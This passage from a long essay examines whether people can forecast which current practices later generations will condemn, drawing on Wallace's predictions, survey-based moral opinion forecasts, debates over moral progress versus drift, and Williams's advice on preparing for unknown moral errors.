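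Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, ten years before Bentham died, and many countries now protect animals from cruelty. These laws fit Bentham's forecast, but he said only that the change may come some day, and such a prediction can never be proved wrong. His forecast was also narrower than people tend to remember. In the same footnote he approved of eating animals, because they do not dread the future and because slaughter is usually quicker and less painful than a natural death. According to the abstract of a dissertation, *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals*, he also defended making them work and hunting them. He objected to tormenting them, so he might well have condemned factory farms, but he did not foresee vegetarianism.

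Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, left a fuller record. In *The Wonderful Century* (1898) he reviewed the nineteenth century's successes and failures and repeatedly said how later generations would judge them. He expected them to condemn the European conquest of Africa, and the Great Powers for standing by during the massacres of Armenians in the 1890s. He thought historians would find his generation morally unfit for the powers science had given it, because it had let millions go hungry while wealth grew faster than ever. He also complained that planters had harmed later generations by clearing tropical hillsides for coffee. Most people today would probably agree with most of these judgements.

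But Wallace was just as sure about phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. He wrote that it would "assuredly attain general acceptance" in the twentieth century, and that people would cite its neglect as an example of scientific prejudice. He also expected the next generation to class vaccination among "the greatest errors of an ignorant and prejudiced age".

He had worked hard on vaccination, and he caught its defenders in real blunders. Official reports, for example, put London's yearly smallpox deaths before vaccination at 2,000 in one place and 5,000 in another. He also pointed out that smallpox had killed fewer than 15 people per million in Leicester, where hardly anyone still vaccinated their children, and 37 per million in the thoroughly vaccinated Army and Navy. But Leicester also isolated smallpox patients and the people they had met. By 1980, vaccination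 campaigns had eradicated the disease.

Wallace made his good and bad forecasts in the same tone. The Times review of the book distinguished between them better, associating the chapters on phrenology and vaccination with the causes of "cranks and faddists" and remarking that some of the other things he attacked were evil "by common consent". If the reviewer was right about that, Wallace needed little foresight for his successes.

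Eugenicists were confident too. In 1904 Francis Galton, who had coined the word "eugenics", told a London audience that it must enter the national conscience like a new religion. About thirty American states passed laws for sterilising people whom officials judged unfit, and in 1930 his hopes would have seemed well founded. Today nearly everyone thinks that kind of eugenics a disgrace. Since later generations can reverse each other's judgements, a forecast of moral opinion needs to specify the date it applies to.

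People remember successful forecasts better than failed ones, which makes past forecasters look more skilful than they were. Suppose a hundred thinkers each predicted a change in moral opinion, and twenty were right. If later writers quote half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, readers will see ten successes and four failures, and conclude that such forecasts come true about 70% of the time. To avoid this, a forecaster has to make predictions about many issues, publish them before the results are known, and compare them with a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing will change.

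### Why some opinions might spread

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and Irina Vartanova, who work in Sweden, have done roughly this. They use what they call *moral argument theory*, which Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out as an account of how opinions spread through ordinary argument:

1. People defend their moral opinions with a few kinds of argument, which appeal to harm, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or purity.
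2. Almost everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. Moral conservatives respond just as much to loyalty, authority and purity, but moral liberals do not.
3. People cannot credibly use every argument for every opinion. Supporters of gay marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to authority and purity.
4. People sometimes hear arguments for views they reject, and occasionally change their minds.
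5. So liberals drift towards whichever opinion appeals to harm, fairness and liberty support best. Conservatives follow, because they hear that opinion defended more and more often.

An opinion has an *argument advantage* if it is easier to defend than its opposite by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty. To measure this, the researchers ask people for their own view on an issue, then ask which arguments could support it and which could support the opposite view. They score how well the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty fit each side and subtract one score from the other, which gives a result between −1 and 1. The opinion that homosexuality can be justified scores 0.57, and the opinion that lying can be justified scores 0.01.

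The theory also has a mathematical model. Let *l* be the share of liberals who hold the opinion with the advantage, *c* the share of conservatives who hold it, and *p* the share of the whole population. In each round a person has a probability *d* of hearing an argument from someone chosen at random, and if they disagree with it, a probability *s* of changing their mind. Liberals who already hold the favoured opinion are harder to move, by a factor that depends on the size of the advantage, *a*. The changes in one round are:

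change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *ds*(*p* − *c*)

Suppose a country has 10,000 liberals and 10,000 conservatives, and half of each group accept gay marriage. One person in ten hears an argument each round, and someone who hears the other side has a 20% chance of changing their mind. If the advantage is 0.5, that chance is only 10% for liberals who accept gay marriage.

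About 250 of the 5,000 liberals who reject gay marriage hear an argument for it, and 50 of them change their minds. About 250 liberals who accept it hear an argument against it, and 25 change theirs. Acceptance among liberals therefore rises by 25 people, from 50% to 50.25%. Among conservatives, 50 people switch in each direction, so acceptance stays the same.

In the second round, arguments for gay marriage are slightly more common, so conservatives begin to move too, but by an average of only a quarter of a person. The gap between the groups then widens and the conservatives speed up. After a hundred rounds, about 69% of liberals and 57% of conservatives accept gay marriage, although nobody has thought of a new argument.

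If a country had no liberals, *p* would equal *c* and opinion would never change. The theory therefore implies that moral opinion changes faster in countries with more liberals and on issues where one side has a larger advantage.

The assumption about liberals is a simplification. They sometimes treat things as sacred, and experiments on which arguments persuade which people have given mixed results. Haidt's research also suggests that people form many moral judgements by intuition. The researchers reply that the model holds even if arguments persuade people only occasionally, and that it is unclear why intuition would push a whole population in one direction. This reply is fair unless something else, such as growing wealth or the decline of religion, pushes the population in one direction.

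### Sixty American opinions

The first real forecast was about the United States, where the General Social Survey has asked people about moral issues for decades, normally every two years. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, predicted the 2020 results for 102 opinions, on subjects such as abortion, gun laws, spanking and free speech for racists. They preregistered the test, publishing their predictions and method before they saw the data.

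The method estimates how the speed of past changes in opinion varied with argument advantage, then uses that relationship to predict a speed for each opinion. It does not need past answers on an issue, so it can produce a forecast for a question that surveys have asked only once.

They tested the method on 63 opinions by forecasting the 2018 survey as if from earlier years. Forecasts from 2010 missed by about 4.5 percentage points, against 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. Forecasts from 2016 were no better than extending trends. A steady drift adds up over time, while random error in a survey does not, so a method that detects drift should do best over long periods.

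The trial was easier than a real forecast, because people rated the arguments after most of the changes had happened. Someone who has seen gay marriage become widely accepted may find the arguments for it easier to think of. Predicting the results of the next survey avoided this problem.

The pandemic delayed the survey, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021, so the researchers extended their forecasts by a year. Interviewers could no longer visit people at home, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent changes in opinion may therefore come from changes in who answered. The survey covered 60 of the 102 opinions.

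| | Argument advantage | Extending past trends | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, all 60 opinions | 68% | 60% | – |
| Variance in the changes explained | 13% | 11% | – |
| Typical error, in percentage points | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Right direction, without 14 opinions | 76% | 61% | – |
| Variance in the changes explained | 39% | 15% | – |
| Typical error, in percentage points | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

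Guessing would have given the right direction half the time. The researchers had said they would count the forecast a success if it came closer to the survey results than an assumption of no change, and it did. But the margin was small, and at 68%, the forecast got the direction right for only about five more of the 60 opinions than past trends did. The 60 opinions also fall into 21 themes, several of which contain similar questions, so they amount to fewer than 60 separate tests.

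The last three rows leave out 14 opinions about police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who want a military takeover. Between the two surveys, a police officer murdered George Floyd, protests spread across the country, and a mob attacked the Capitol. People turned against free speech for advocates of a military takeover, so the forecast did worse on that theme than assuming no change would have.

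The researchers had not planned to exclude these opinions. Their reason is sensible, and they did not simply drop the worst results, since they kept the question about spanking, which the forecast missed by almost ten points. The result without the excluded opinions is good evidence that argument advantage affects opinion when little else is happening. But nobody in 2018 could have known which 14 opinions to leave out, so 68% and 13% are the better measures of how well the method forecasts.

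Strimling and colleagues expected their method to noticeably outperform trend projection only from 2022, and they published predictions for every second year to 2030. The survey ran again in 2022 and 2024, but a published check of the forecasts against those results is hard to find.

### Thirty-three issues around the world

Americans might be unusual, so Strimling and colleagues later tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. They recruited 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments. The ratings agreed almost perfectly between the two countries, between men and women, and between younger and older people.

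They had preregistered two tests on parts of the data. A correlation of 1 would mean that argument advantage predicted the relative speed of every change exactly, and 0 that it was no help. The correlation was 0.87 on ten issues in 50 societies, and 0.54 on fifteen issues in 14 societies. With so few issues, both figures are uncertain, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.83. On all the data the correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation in how fast opinions changed.

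The earlier *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and past trends in opinion on 35 policies. These results test an explanation and are not forecasts, because the changes had already happened when people rated the arguments.

Other findings also supported the theory. Opinions moved in similar directions in different groups of societies, and the pattern in earlier years resembled the pattern in later years. Opinions also moved faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. They tended to move away from the side that had an advantage in arguments from loyalty, authority and purity.

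The table below gives some of the results. The last column shows how support for an opinion held at first by half the population would change over ten years at each average rate.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | A 50% share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 65% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 44% |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 59% |
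| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 63% |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 44% |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 53% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 41% |

The forecasts fail most clearly on immigrants' rights. Appeals to harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this has fallen. The researchers suggest this is because migration has increased and people worry about its economic and social effects, which a theory with a fixed set of arguments leaves out. That is plausible, but the circumstances around other issues can change too. The failure is also some evidence against the view that moral concern will keep widening, since it involves people whom a society may easily overlook.

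Approval of parents beating their children rose a little across 35 countries, although the arguments favour disapproval, which is another miss for the theory. Opinion moved the way the theory implies on 15 of the 19 issues where one side had an advantage of at least 0.2, but on only four of the other 14, where the arguments were more evenly balanced. A forecaster should therefore give weight to the arguments only when one side has a large advantage.

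About a dozen of the 33 issues concern sex or marriage, and homosexuality appears twice. If prosperity or contraception had loosened sexual morals independently of argument, that alone would have produced part of the correlation. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist, argued that people who grow up in prosperity care less about security and more about self-expression. His theory and the Swedish researchers' could both be right, since prosperity might make more people morally liberal. But the researchers note that nobody has yet used Inglehart's theory to predict how fast opinion will change on each issue.

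Some standards have also become stricter. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, such as how to behave in an office or a park. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, people had become more tolerant of most behaviour but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate kinds, so a forecast that every norm would relax would have been wrong. The stricter judgements partly fit the theory, because concern about harm can lead people to forbid things as well as permit them.

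### Social scientists against simple rules

Experts without a theory of this kind have done less well. In 2020 a large group called the Forecasting Collaborative invited social scientists to predict changes in American society. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The twelve measures included life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and bias against African Americans and Asian Americans. Each team received several years of monthly data and could use any method.

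In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the twelve months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months with newer data. The organisers compared the forecasts with three simple rules: assume the historical average, assume random movement from the latest figure, or extend a straight line. The social scientists beat all three rules on only one of the twelve measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. Overall, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public who had seen the same data.

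About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament these teams did no better than the public. Teams that used the past data, simpler models or published research on the subject did better, as did those with experience of earlier forecasting competitions. Grossmann and colleagues found no link between a team's confidence and its accuracy, which is consistent with Wallace's work.

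The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast. The teams' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, because many of the measures jumped and then began to return to normal. Having newer data improved the forecasts more than forecasting less far ahead did. The same teams forecast November 2020 to April 2021 more accurately in October than they had in May.

These results do not conflict much with the Swedish ones. The teams were forecasting month by month, over periods in which an election or a protest can easily outweigh any gradual change. Most of their measures were not of moral opinions. The closest were four measures of racial bias, and the teams in the second tournament beat the simple rules on all of them. Still, the comparison suggests that expertise in how societies work is not enough to foresee how they will change. The Swedish researchers also had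 the advantage of committing to a single, simple measure.

### What these methods cannot reach

The best forecasts of moral opinion cover about ten years, but people who talk about the judgement of later generations usually have a century or more in mind. The odds of holding an opinion are the number of people who hold it for each person who does not. Every decade, these odds have multiplied by about 1.9 for acceptance of homosexuality and about 1.3 for acceptance of abortion. If one person in ten now thinks zoos are wrong, opposition to zoos would become the majority view in about 34 years at the first rate. At the second, it would take more than 90 years, which is longer than any of these surveys has run. Nobody knows whether the arguments, or the number of people who respond to them, would stay the same for that long.

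Correctly forecasting which way moral opinion will move falls far short of predicting that later generations will condemn a practice. If opposition to zoos rose from 10% to 14% over the next decade, a forecast of growing opposition would be correct, but people two generations later might still visit zoos.

The tests also cover only issues that someone has thought to put in a survey. None of the 33 international issues is about prisons, meat or the environment, three of the four areas in which Appiah expected later generations to condemn current practices. Researchers could easily measure the argument advantage of opinions on these subjects. This would add to Appiah's signs, because the measure takes account of arguments for a practice as well as against it. But neither the measure nor the signs can help with an error that nobody has described yet.

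All these methods forecast what people will think, and people can find a false opinion easy to defend. Support for immigrants' rights has fallen in many countries, but that does not show that immigrants deserve fewer rights.

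## Whether later judges would be right, and what their verdict should change now

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that even a perfect forecast of moral opinion could not show which opinions are right. This was part of his case against Marx, who thought that moral standards depend on social conditions and expected the morality of the working class to prevail under socialism. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Popper complained that Hegel had justified the existing standards of the state by treating might as right, and that Marx had done the same with future might. *Moral futurism* is the view that whatever morality will prevail is the right one. Popper replied that people who know which morality will win must still make a moral decision about whether to support it.

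In the summer of 1940, many people in occupied Europe expected Germany to rule the continent for generations. If they had been right, schools would have taught their great-grandchildren to approve of the conquest. That prospect was a reason to be afraid or to fight back, but it was not a reason to think the conquest just.

Most people who tell their opponents that they are on the wrong side of history probably aren't futurists, though they can sound like it. When Martin Luther King said in 1967 that the arc of the moral universe bends toward justice, he treated justice as separate from the direction of history and had faith that history would reach it. A futurist would have to say that justice is wherever the arc ends up. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer writes that people who think God created the earth in 4004 BC are on the wrong side of history, but he is relying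 on the evidence that convinced the experts.

Appeals to the judgement of later generations are sometimes closer to threats. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, describes an argument that people should give up meat now if they don't want later generations to despise them. This gives people a reason to want to be seen on the winning side, and it would have worked just as well in 1910 to win support for eugenics from someone who could see that it was coming into fashion.

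A later verdict can still be evidence that a practice is wrong, even if it doesn't make the practice wrong, just as a doctor's opinion can be evidence of an illness without causing it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely later judges are to condemn a practice if it is wrong than if it is not. In her calculations about zoos, Ruth assumed that judges were right nine times out of ten, but that figure was invented, and real judges might do much worse.

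Later judges will know how things turned out, which is why Williams thinks Congress was arrogant to pass Prohibition as a constitutional amendment in 1917. Later legislators would know far more about the effects of a ban on alcohol, yet they could not repeal it without a supermajority. Later judges may also have less at stake, and so less need to make excuses for a practice. A reader of the economics site Econlib predicted that people will find it easy to be horrified by slaughterhouses once they can buy tasty meat grown in vats, and remarked that most people are very moral "unless it's expensive". But neither advantage helps much with a question such as whether a fetus has the same right to life as an adult.

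### Whether moral change has been progress

If moral opinion has generally improved, there is some reason to expect that the next change will be an improvement too. Huemer makes the boldest case that moral opinion has improved. He argues that the world has been moving towards liberalism for millennia, and much faster in the last two centuries. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Slavery is now illegal in every country. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. The murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

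Huemer argues that these changes do not look random, because they concern many different issues but fit one outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. Historians can explain some of them separately. Abraham Lincoln, for example, freed slaves partly to help the North win the Civil War, and slavery may have suited farming better than industry. But it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had also given women the vote, discredited torture and made war seem less glorious at around the same time. Huemer thinks the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people are gradually discovering this, as they did with the age of the earth.

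His account of how they find out does not require anyone to be very wise. In every society, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and can see a little past its norms. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought they could not be trusted to keep a promise. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents, and many have more influence because they are writers, professors or politicians. Society moves a little in their direction, and the next reformers start from there.

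Eugenicists fit this description uncomfortably well. Francis Galton and his followers, who included eminent scientists and politicians, were ahead of public opinion and thought themselves unusually rational. Huemer could reply that later reformers discredited eugenics, and that he is describing a tendency over centuries. That is a reasonable defence of the long trend, but it means any particular generation's verdict is much weaker evidence than the trend.

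The trend may also have a different cause. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), two characters discuss why people dress more plainly than they did at the French court. Ornate clothes once showed that their wearer was rich, but they stopped being impressive after the Industrial Revolution, when anyone could buy them. Plain dress spread widely and in one direction, yet nobody thinks it is objectively correct. One character suggests that liberal morals are likewise a side effect of growing wealth, an explanation she credits to the economist Robin Hanson. A single cause like this would explain changes on many issues at once, so Huemer could no longer say that his rivals must rely on coincidence.

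Huemer considers whether people have genes that make them liberal when they are rich and safe. He answers that the rich and safe people of the past were aristocrats, who were not liberal. This counts against the idea that a person's own wealth makes them liberal, but counts less against the idea that the wealth of a whole society does. He adds that evolution could not have prepared people for rich societies, since there were none. But people's morals could respond to prosperity without a gene for doing so, just as plain dress spread without one.

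Even if wealth caused the trend toward liberalism, the trend could still be an improvement. Wealth also pays for telescopes, and that does not discredit astronomy. But the wealth theory does undermine Huemer's claim that only the truth of liberalism can explain the trend.

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell believe that moral progress has happened but are much less confident that it will continue. According to Sauer and colleagues, the two think human moral psychology is flexible enough for people to care about strangers in favourable conditions, such as those of some modern societies. They also suggest that violence fell in Europe mainly because early modern states became better at keeping the peace, rather than because people became less inclined to kill. If so, the murder rate is poor evidence of a change in values. They write that the moral arc has bent towards justice only recently,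 and that this progress is "not inevitable or perhaps even probable", because it needs a great deal of cultural and institutional support.

If they are right, how reliable later judges are depends on how those judges live. Ruth should worry more if a prosperous, peaceful and free society will condemn zoos than if a hungry one will, because the hungry society might object only to giving lions meat that people could eat.

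In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer is more hopeful than Buchanan and Powell, though he thinks progress does not require moral facts. He argues that several ordinary processes push societies towards improvement. As societies grow, they admit more people to the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms. Scientific findings discredit prejudices about groups, social movements win rights, and people who try new ways of living show others that the old rules were unnecessary. Institutions then preserve these gains for the next generation. Sauer accepts that there will be periods of decline and does not think history has a fixed destination.

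Sauer also rejects Huemer's argument from convergence. He thinks there is strong evidence that people in all cultures and periods have shared the same basic values, so societies never disagreed enough to converge. The two philosophers may be describing different things, since most societies have valued fairness and forbidden unprovoked killing but have disagreed widely about whom those rules protect. If Sauer is right about basic values, Ruth cannot easily dismiss the verdict of later judges as the product of a foreign morality. But she might still doubt that the processes he describes always favour improvement, since armies and empires have also taught large numbers of strangers to cooperate.

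### Drift and reversal

Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values. Branwen thinks this is because people who believe in progress overlook whatever their own society has stopped caring about. The Greeks and Romans consulted gods on matters of state and were careful not to offend them. Families in many ancient societies fed their dead, in some places through tubes leading into the grave. Some Egyptian mummies were later made into brown paint. Today people sell the family home for a good price, courts set aside the conditions in old wills, and few people can name their great-grandparents.

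Branwen quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Lewis said that nobody would call a man humane for not setting mousetraps if he thought there were no mice in the house. The end of witch trials is therefore not a clear case of moral progress. But by the same reasoning, if the gods don't exist, people who neglect their temples wrong nobody, so a fair count of moral progress should leave out both witches and gods.

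Prisoners are a much better example for Branwen, because nobody doubts that they exist. The estimates he cites for solitary confinement and sexual abuse in American prisons are about twice Appiah's, and he doubts that such punishment is kinder than flogging, since people could at least count the lashes. He also notes that judicial torture has come and gone. Some northern European countries used little of it before Roman rule and a great deal under it, then relied mostly on juries and fines. Their governments took up torture again when they revived Roman law and later abandoned it, so Huemer's four centuries of progress against torture are only the latest part of that history.

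Some of the apparent progress may also depend on safety. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and Branwen suggests this is because no traitor could now seriously endanger the country. If he is right, this leniency would end if the country lost that safety, much as Buchanan and Powell would expect.

Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* (Overcoming Bias) that modern culture is drifting. The world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and any whose customs did too much harm could die out. These merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single elite culture that covers most of the world. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures now rarely die. Their environment is also changing fast, with the world economy doubling in less than twenty years, and people's greatest heroes are activists whose reforms have little to do with what helps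 a culture survive.

Hanson is particularly concerned about falling birth rates. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubted that falling fertility would leave the Amish and Mennonites, who have large families, dominant within two centuries. The commenter thought a lot could happen in fifty or a hundred years, and that these groups might adopt liberal values as they grew.

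Hanson worries that cultures are drifting away from what helps them last, which is different from drifting away from what is right. A culture can last because it conquers its neighbours. His argument therefore doesn't show that later judges will be wrong, but it weakens Huemer's evidence. If most countries now share one culture, their agreement about slavery or democracy may come from copying rather than from each finding the truth for itself.

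Suppose that each of eleven countries has a 60% chance of being right about some practice. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the first, all eleven will agree, which looks like stronger evidence, but they will be right only 60% of the time. Agreement among later judges who all belong to one world culture would be less informative for the same reason.

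Moral opinion could also go backwards. Appiah asked which practices people will one day condemn, and in Marginal Revolution's *On which issues will we become less moral?*, the economist Tyler Cowen responded by asking which condemned practices will return to favour. He thought Americans were already becoming more willing to accept torture and the loss of privacy. He expected rising health costs to make euthanasia more popular, and genetic testing to make discrimination more acceptable. He predicted that pre-emptive war would return, and he thought tolerance of gay people was as likely to fall as to rise.

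Not everyone would consider all of these changes to be for the worse, since many people support euthanasia out of compassion. Cowen's guess about gay people is also doubtful, because the case for tolerance has a large argument advantage. But his list is a good test of how far anyone trusts later generations. If nearly everyone in 2100 approved of torturing suspects and thought people today were squeamish, most readers would conclude that the later judges were wrong, rather than take their approval as evidence for torture.

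That conclusion seems right, but it creates a difficulty. People will learn nothing from later judges if they trust only those who agree with them. They need to decide in advance what would make a judge reliable, such as being able to argue freely, having heard from those the practice affects and not profiting from it. A society that tortured suspects and punished anyone who complained would fail the first two tests, whether or not it condemned zoos.

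### Why people approve of the values they inherit

Most people today are fairly sure that moral change has so far been for the better. But even random change would look like progress to them, because the views of recent generations tend to be closer to their own than those of distant generations.

Approval of past change is therefore weak evidence that it was progress. If people are 95% likely to approve after either real progress or drift, their approval gives no information about which happened. *Value evolution*, an online essay, goes further and claims that there can be no evidence of moral improvement, even in principle, because a society that agreed other values were better would already have adopted them.

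Approval is not quite automatic, because people sometimes think that their own society has declined. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that modern ideas of moral right and wrong make little sense without a belief in divine law, and MacIntyre thought the Enlightenment had left Western morality incoherent. So approval is weak evidence of progress. If people approve 95% of the time after progress and 85% of the time after drift, someone who first thought the two equally likely should be about 53% confident of progress after learning that people approve.

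Philosophers who study moral progress face a similar problem. Sauer and colleagues note that many of them, including Buchanan and Powell, start with changes that most people agree were improvements and then ask how they came about. Critics object that this takes the present outlook, and particularly a Western version of it, for granted.

Better evidence would be something likely after progress but unlikely after drift. For instance, people who escaped from slavery had lived both enslaved and free, and very few chose to go back. Their choice is a much stronger reason to think abolition was progress than the satisfaction of people who have never seen a slave. No one can give similar evidence about a practice that hasn't ended yet, and zoo animals cannot tell us about their experience.

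Later judges will also be satisfied with their own values, so their confidence should not persuade Ruth that they are right. Their reasons might, but she can look for those now.

### Imagining that posterity condemns us

The economist Bryan Caplan recommends imagining condemnation by later generations, though he puts little trust in their verdict. In a 2013 Econlib post prompted by the film *12 Years a Slave*, he argued that later people will blame us only for "evil in plain sight", which anyone could recognise without a long chain of reasoning. White Southerners saw slavery every day and thought nothing of it because their neighbours thought nothing of it.

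Caplan suggested that liberals might expect later people to condemn how we treat animals, conservatives how we treat fetuses, and libertarians how we treat foreigners. On foreigners, he asked why people would be outraged if Alabama barred black people from office jobs but accept a law that bars Mexicans from every job in the United States.

He admitted that knowing for certain that later generations would condemn any of these would be "far from a conclusive argument" against it, because the later judges might be mistaken. He thought the exercise was useful because people who can't take comfort in agreeing with everyone else have to think about the arguments.

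This is a sensible use of the prediction, and it works even if moral opinion is only drifting. But Caplan was probably too optimistic about the slaveholders when he thought that Southerners would have been ready for an honest discussion if they had known slavery would become unpopular. Thomas Jefferson seems to have foreseen the end of slavery, but he kept his slaves. As a reader of the post pointed out, Southerners became more defensive and more racist when opinion in Britain and elsewhere turned against slavery.

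The exercise can also fail when people predict that posterity will share their politics, as many of the readers did in their suggestions. One thought later people would be appalled by how little we did about climate change, and another thought they would be appalled that anyone wanted to make them poorer to stop it. A third objected that the point was to think of things you *don't* currently consider wrong. That is much harder, but possible. One reader wrote that the exercise had helped turn him into a vegan, and that he had also thought hard about abortion and still supported a right to it.

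### Acting before anyone knows what is wrong

In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Hopster identify eight ways in which the prospect of such revolutions might matter to people now, without claiming that any of them is correct. Some concern what people should believe and others what they should do, and they depend to different degrees on ethical and metaethical assumptions. Danaher says on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that one of the paper's main findings is how much the right response depends on whether people are certain about the future.

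If Ruth were certain that later people will condemn zoos, and trusted their judgement, she should change her mind and stop going. If she were certain of their verdict but attributed it to drift, she might instead write down the best defence of zoos while people can still understand it. If she were unsure whether opinion will change, she might keep her view and still oppose a fifty-year contract for a new elephant house. If she were a relativist, she could say that the later verdict mattered to her only where it rested on values she already held.

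Williams has the most detailed advice for people who are fairly sure that their society is doing something terrible but don't know what it is. One option is to play safe on each issue separately, for example by becoming vegan if they are unsure whether animals matter. But Williams points out that some issues have no safe side, since a country can fight too many wars or too few. Playing safe is also expensive, and money that a society spends on protecting the environment can't be used to feed the hungry. And people can't play safe on issues that have never occurred to them.

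Society could also try to do as little as possible, in the hope of doing no harm. Williams rejects this because the catastrophe may be a failure to help, and because people living so cautiously would never learn enough to do better.

Williams recommends preparing for whatever the error turns out to be. People will have to recognise it and then be able to stop it, and they can make both easier now. Recognising and stopping an error usually takes several kinds of knowledge. A philosopher might work out that it is wrong to kill self-aware animals, a biologist might discover that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer might design a net that spares them. This knowledge must then reach the people who fish, or a legislature that can regulate them, before it helps the dolphins. So Williams wants faster progress in ethics and science, and a public that takes up good ideas more readily.

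He thinks this is worth sacrifices on the scale of a war, because the hidden wrong may be as bad as slavery. He would consider lower living standards to pay for science and education, less privacy so that researchers could collect more data about people, and schools that concentrate on the most talented children, if these measures would speed up progress. He compares the duty to prepare with that of a man with growing thoughts of murder. The man does nothing wrong today by going shopping instead of seeing a psychiatrist, but he ought to see one.

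The man knows what he is trying to prevent and who can help him. Williams does not know what he is trying to prevent, and he leaves it to sociologists to discover which reforms would produce moral progress. But the sacrifices are certain. He admits that extreme measures might be among those that later people need to reverse. Later generations might well condemn neglecting ordinary pupils for the sake of gifted ones.

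Williams's advice about stopping an error would cost less to follow and is more convincing. A country that saves money can afford to compensate its victims and retrain workers. If Americans decided to give up meat, for example, half a million people in the meat industry would need other jobs. He also regrets that many American towns are too spread out to live in without cars, so they would have to be almost completely rebuilt if cars turned out to be a serious wrong. He wants designers of everything from cities to household appliances to make their products easy to alter.

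Williams also wants laws to be easy to change. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery in the states. The states never ratified it. Williams thinks even its supporters should have seen that they might be wrong about slavery. He recommends *sunset clauses*, which end a law after a set time unless legislators vote to keep it.

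The possibility of moral reversal is a serious problem for this part of his advice. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery four years after the Corwin Amendment, is as hard to repeal as any other amendment. Flexible laws help later people whose moral judgement is better than ours, but also those who have come to approve of torture.

Suppose that a later majority that wants to repeal a law is right 70% of the time, and that making the law hard to repeal would block good and bad repeals alike. If a mistaken repeal does as much harm as a correct one does good, the law should be easy to repeal. But if a mistaken repeal does three times as much harm, the expected harm is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, against an expected benefit of 0.7, and it is better to make repeal difficult. At that ratio, easy repeal is better only if the majority is right more than 75% of the time.

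A sunset clause would have suited Prohibition, since people who had lived with the ban could have let it lapse, but it would be dangerous in a ban on slavery, because the ban would expire if a later legislature didn't care enough to renew it.

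## Hindsight and the fair criticism of factual mistakes

People today are the later generation for everyone who lived before them. They know why wounds fester and what comets are made of, so they find many mistakes in the past. But they can mean different things when they criticise someone for being wrong.

Suppose a shipowner in 1870 believes that his ship is sound, and it breaks up in a mild swell. People can criticise his belief as *false*. They can also call it *unreasonable* if his carpenter had told him that the hull was rotten and he had no good reason to doubt him. Or they can *blame him for having poor evidence*, for example if every report he received was favourable because he had told the inspectors not to look below the waterline. His belief was then reasonable given those reports, but it was his fault that he had no others.

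In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about a ship that then sinks. The wreck shows only that his belief was false. Whether he was unreasonable or to blame depends on what evidence he had and how he came by it, not on whether the ship arrived. Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had made many safe voyages, though he would not have been found out.

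### Knowing how it turned out

People who know how something turned out find it hard to judge as if they did not, and they tend to overrate how foreseeable the outcome was. This tendency is called *hindsight bias*. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), he gave students in Israel a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account included reasons to expect either side to win. For instance, the Gurkhas were brave and knew the mountains, but there were only about 12,000 of them.

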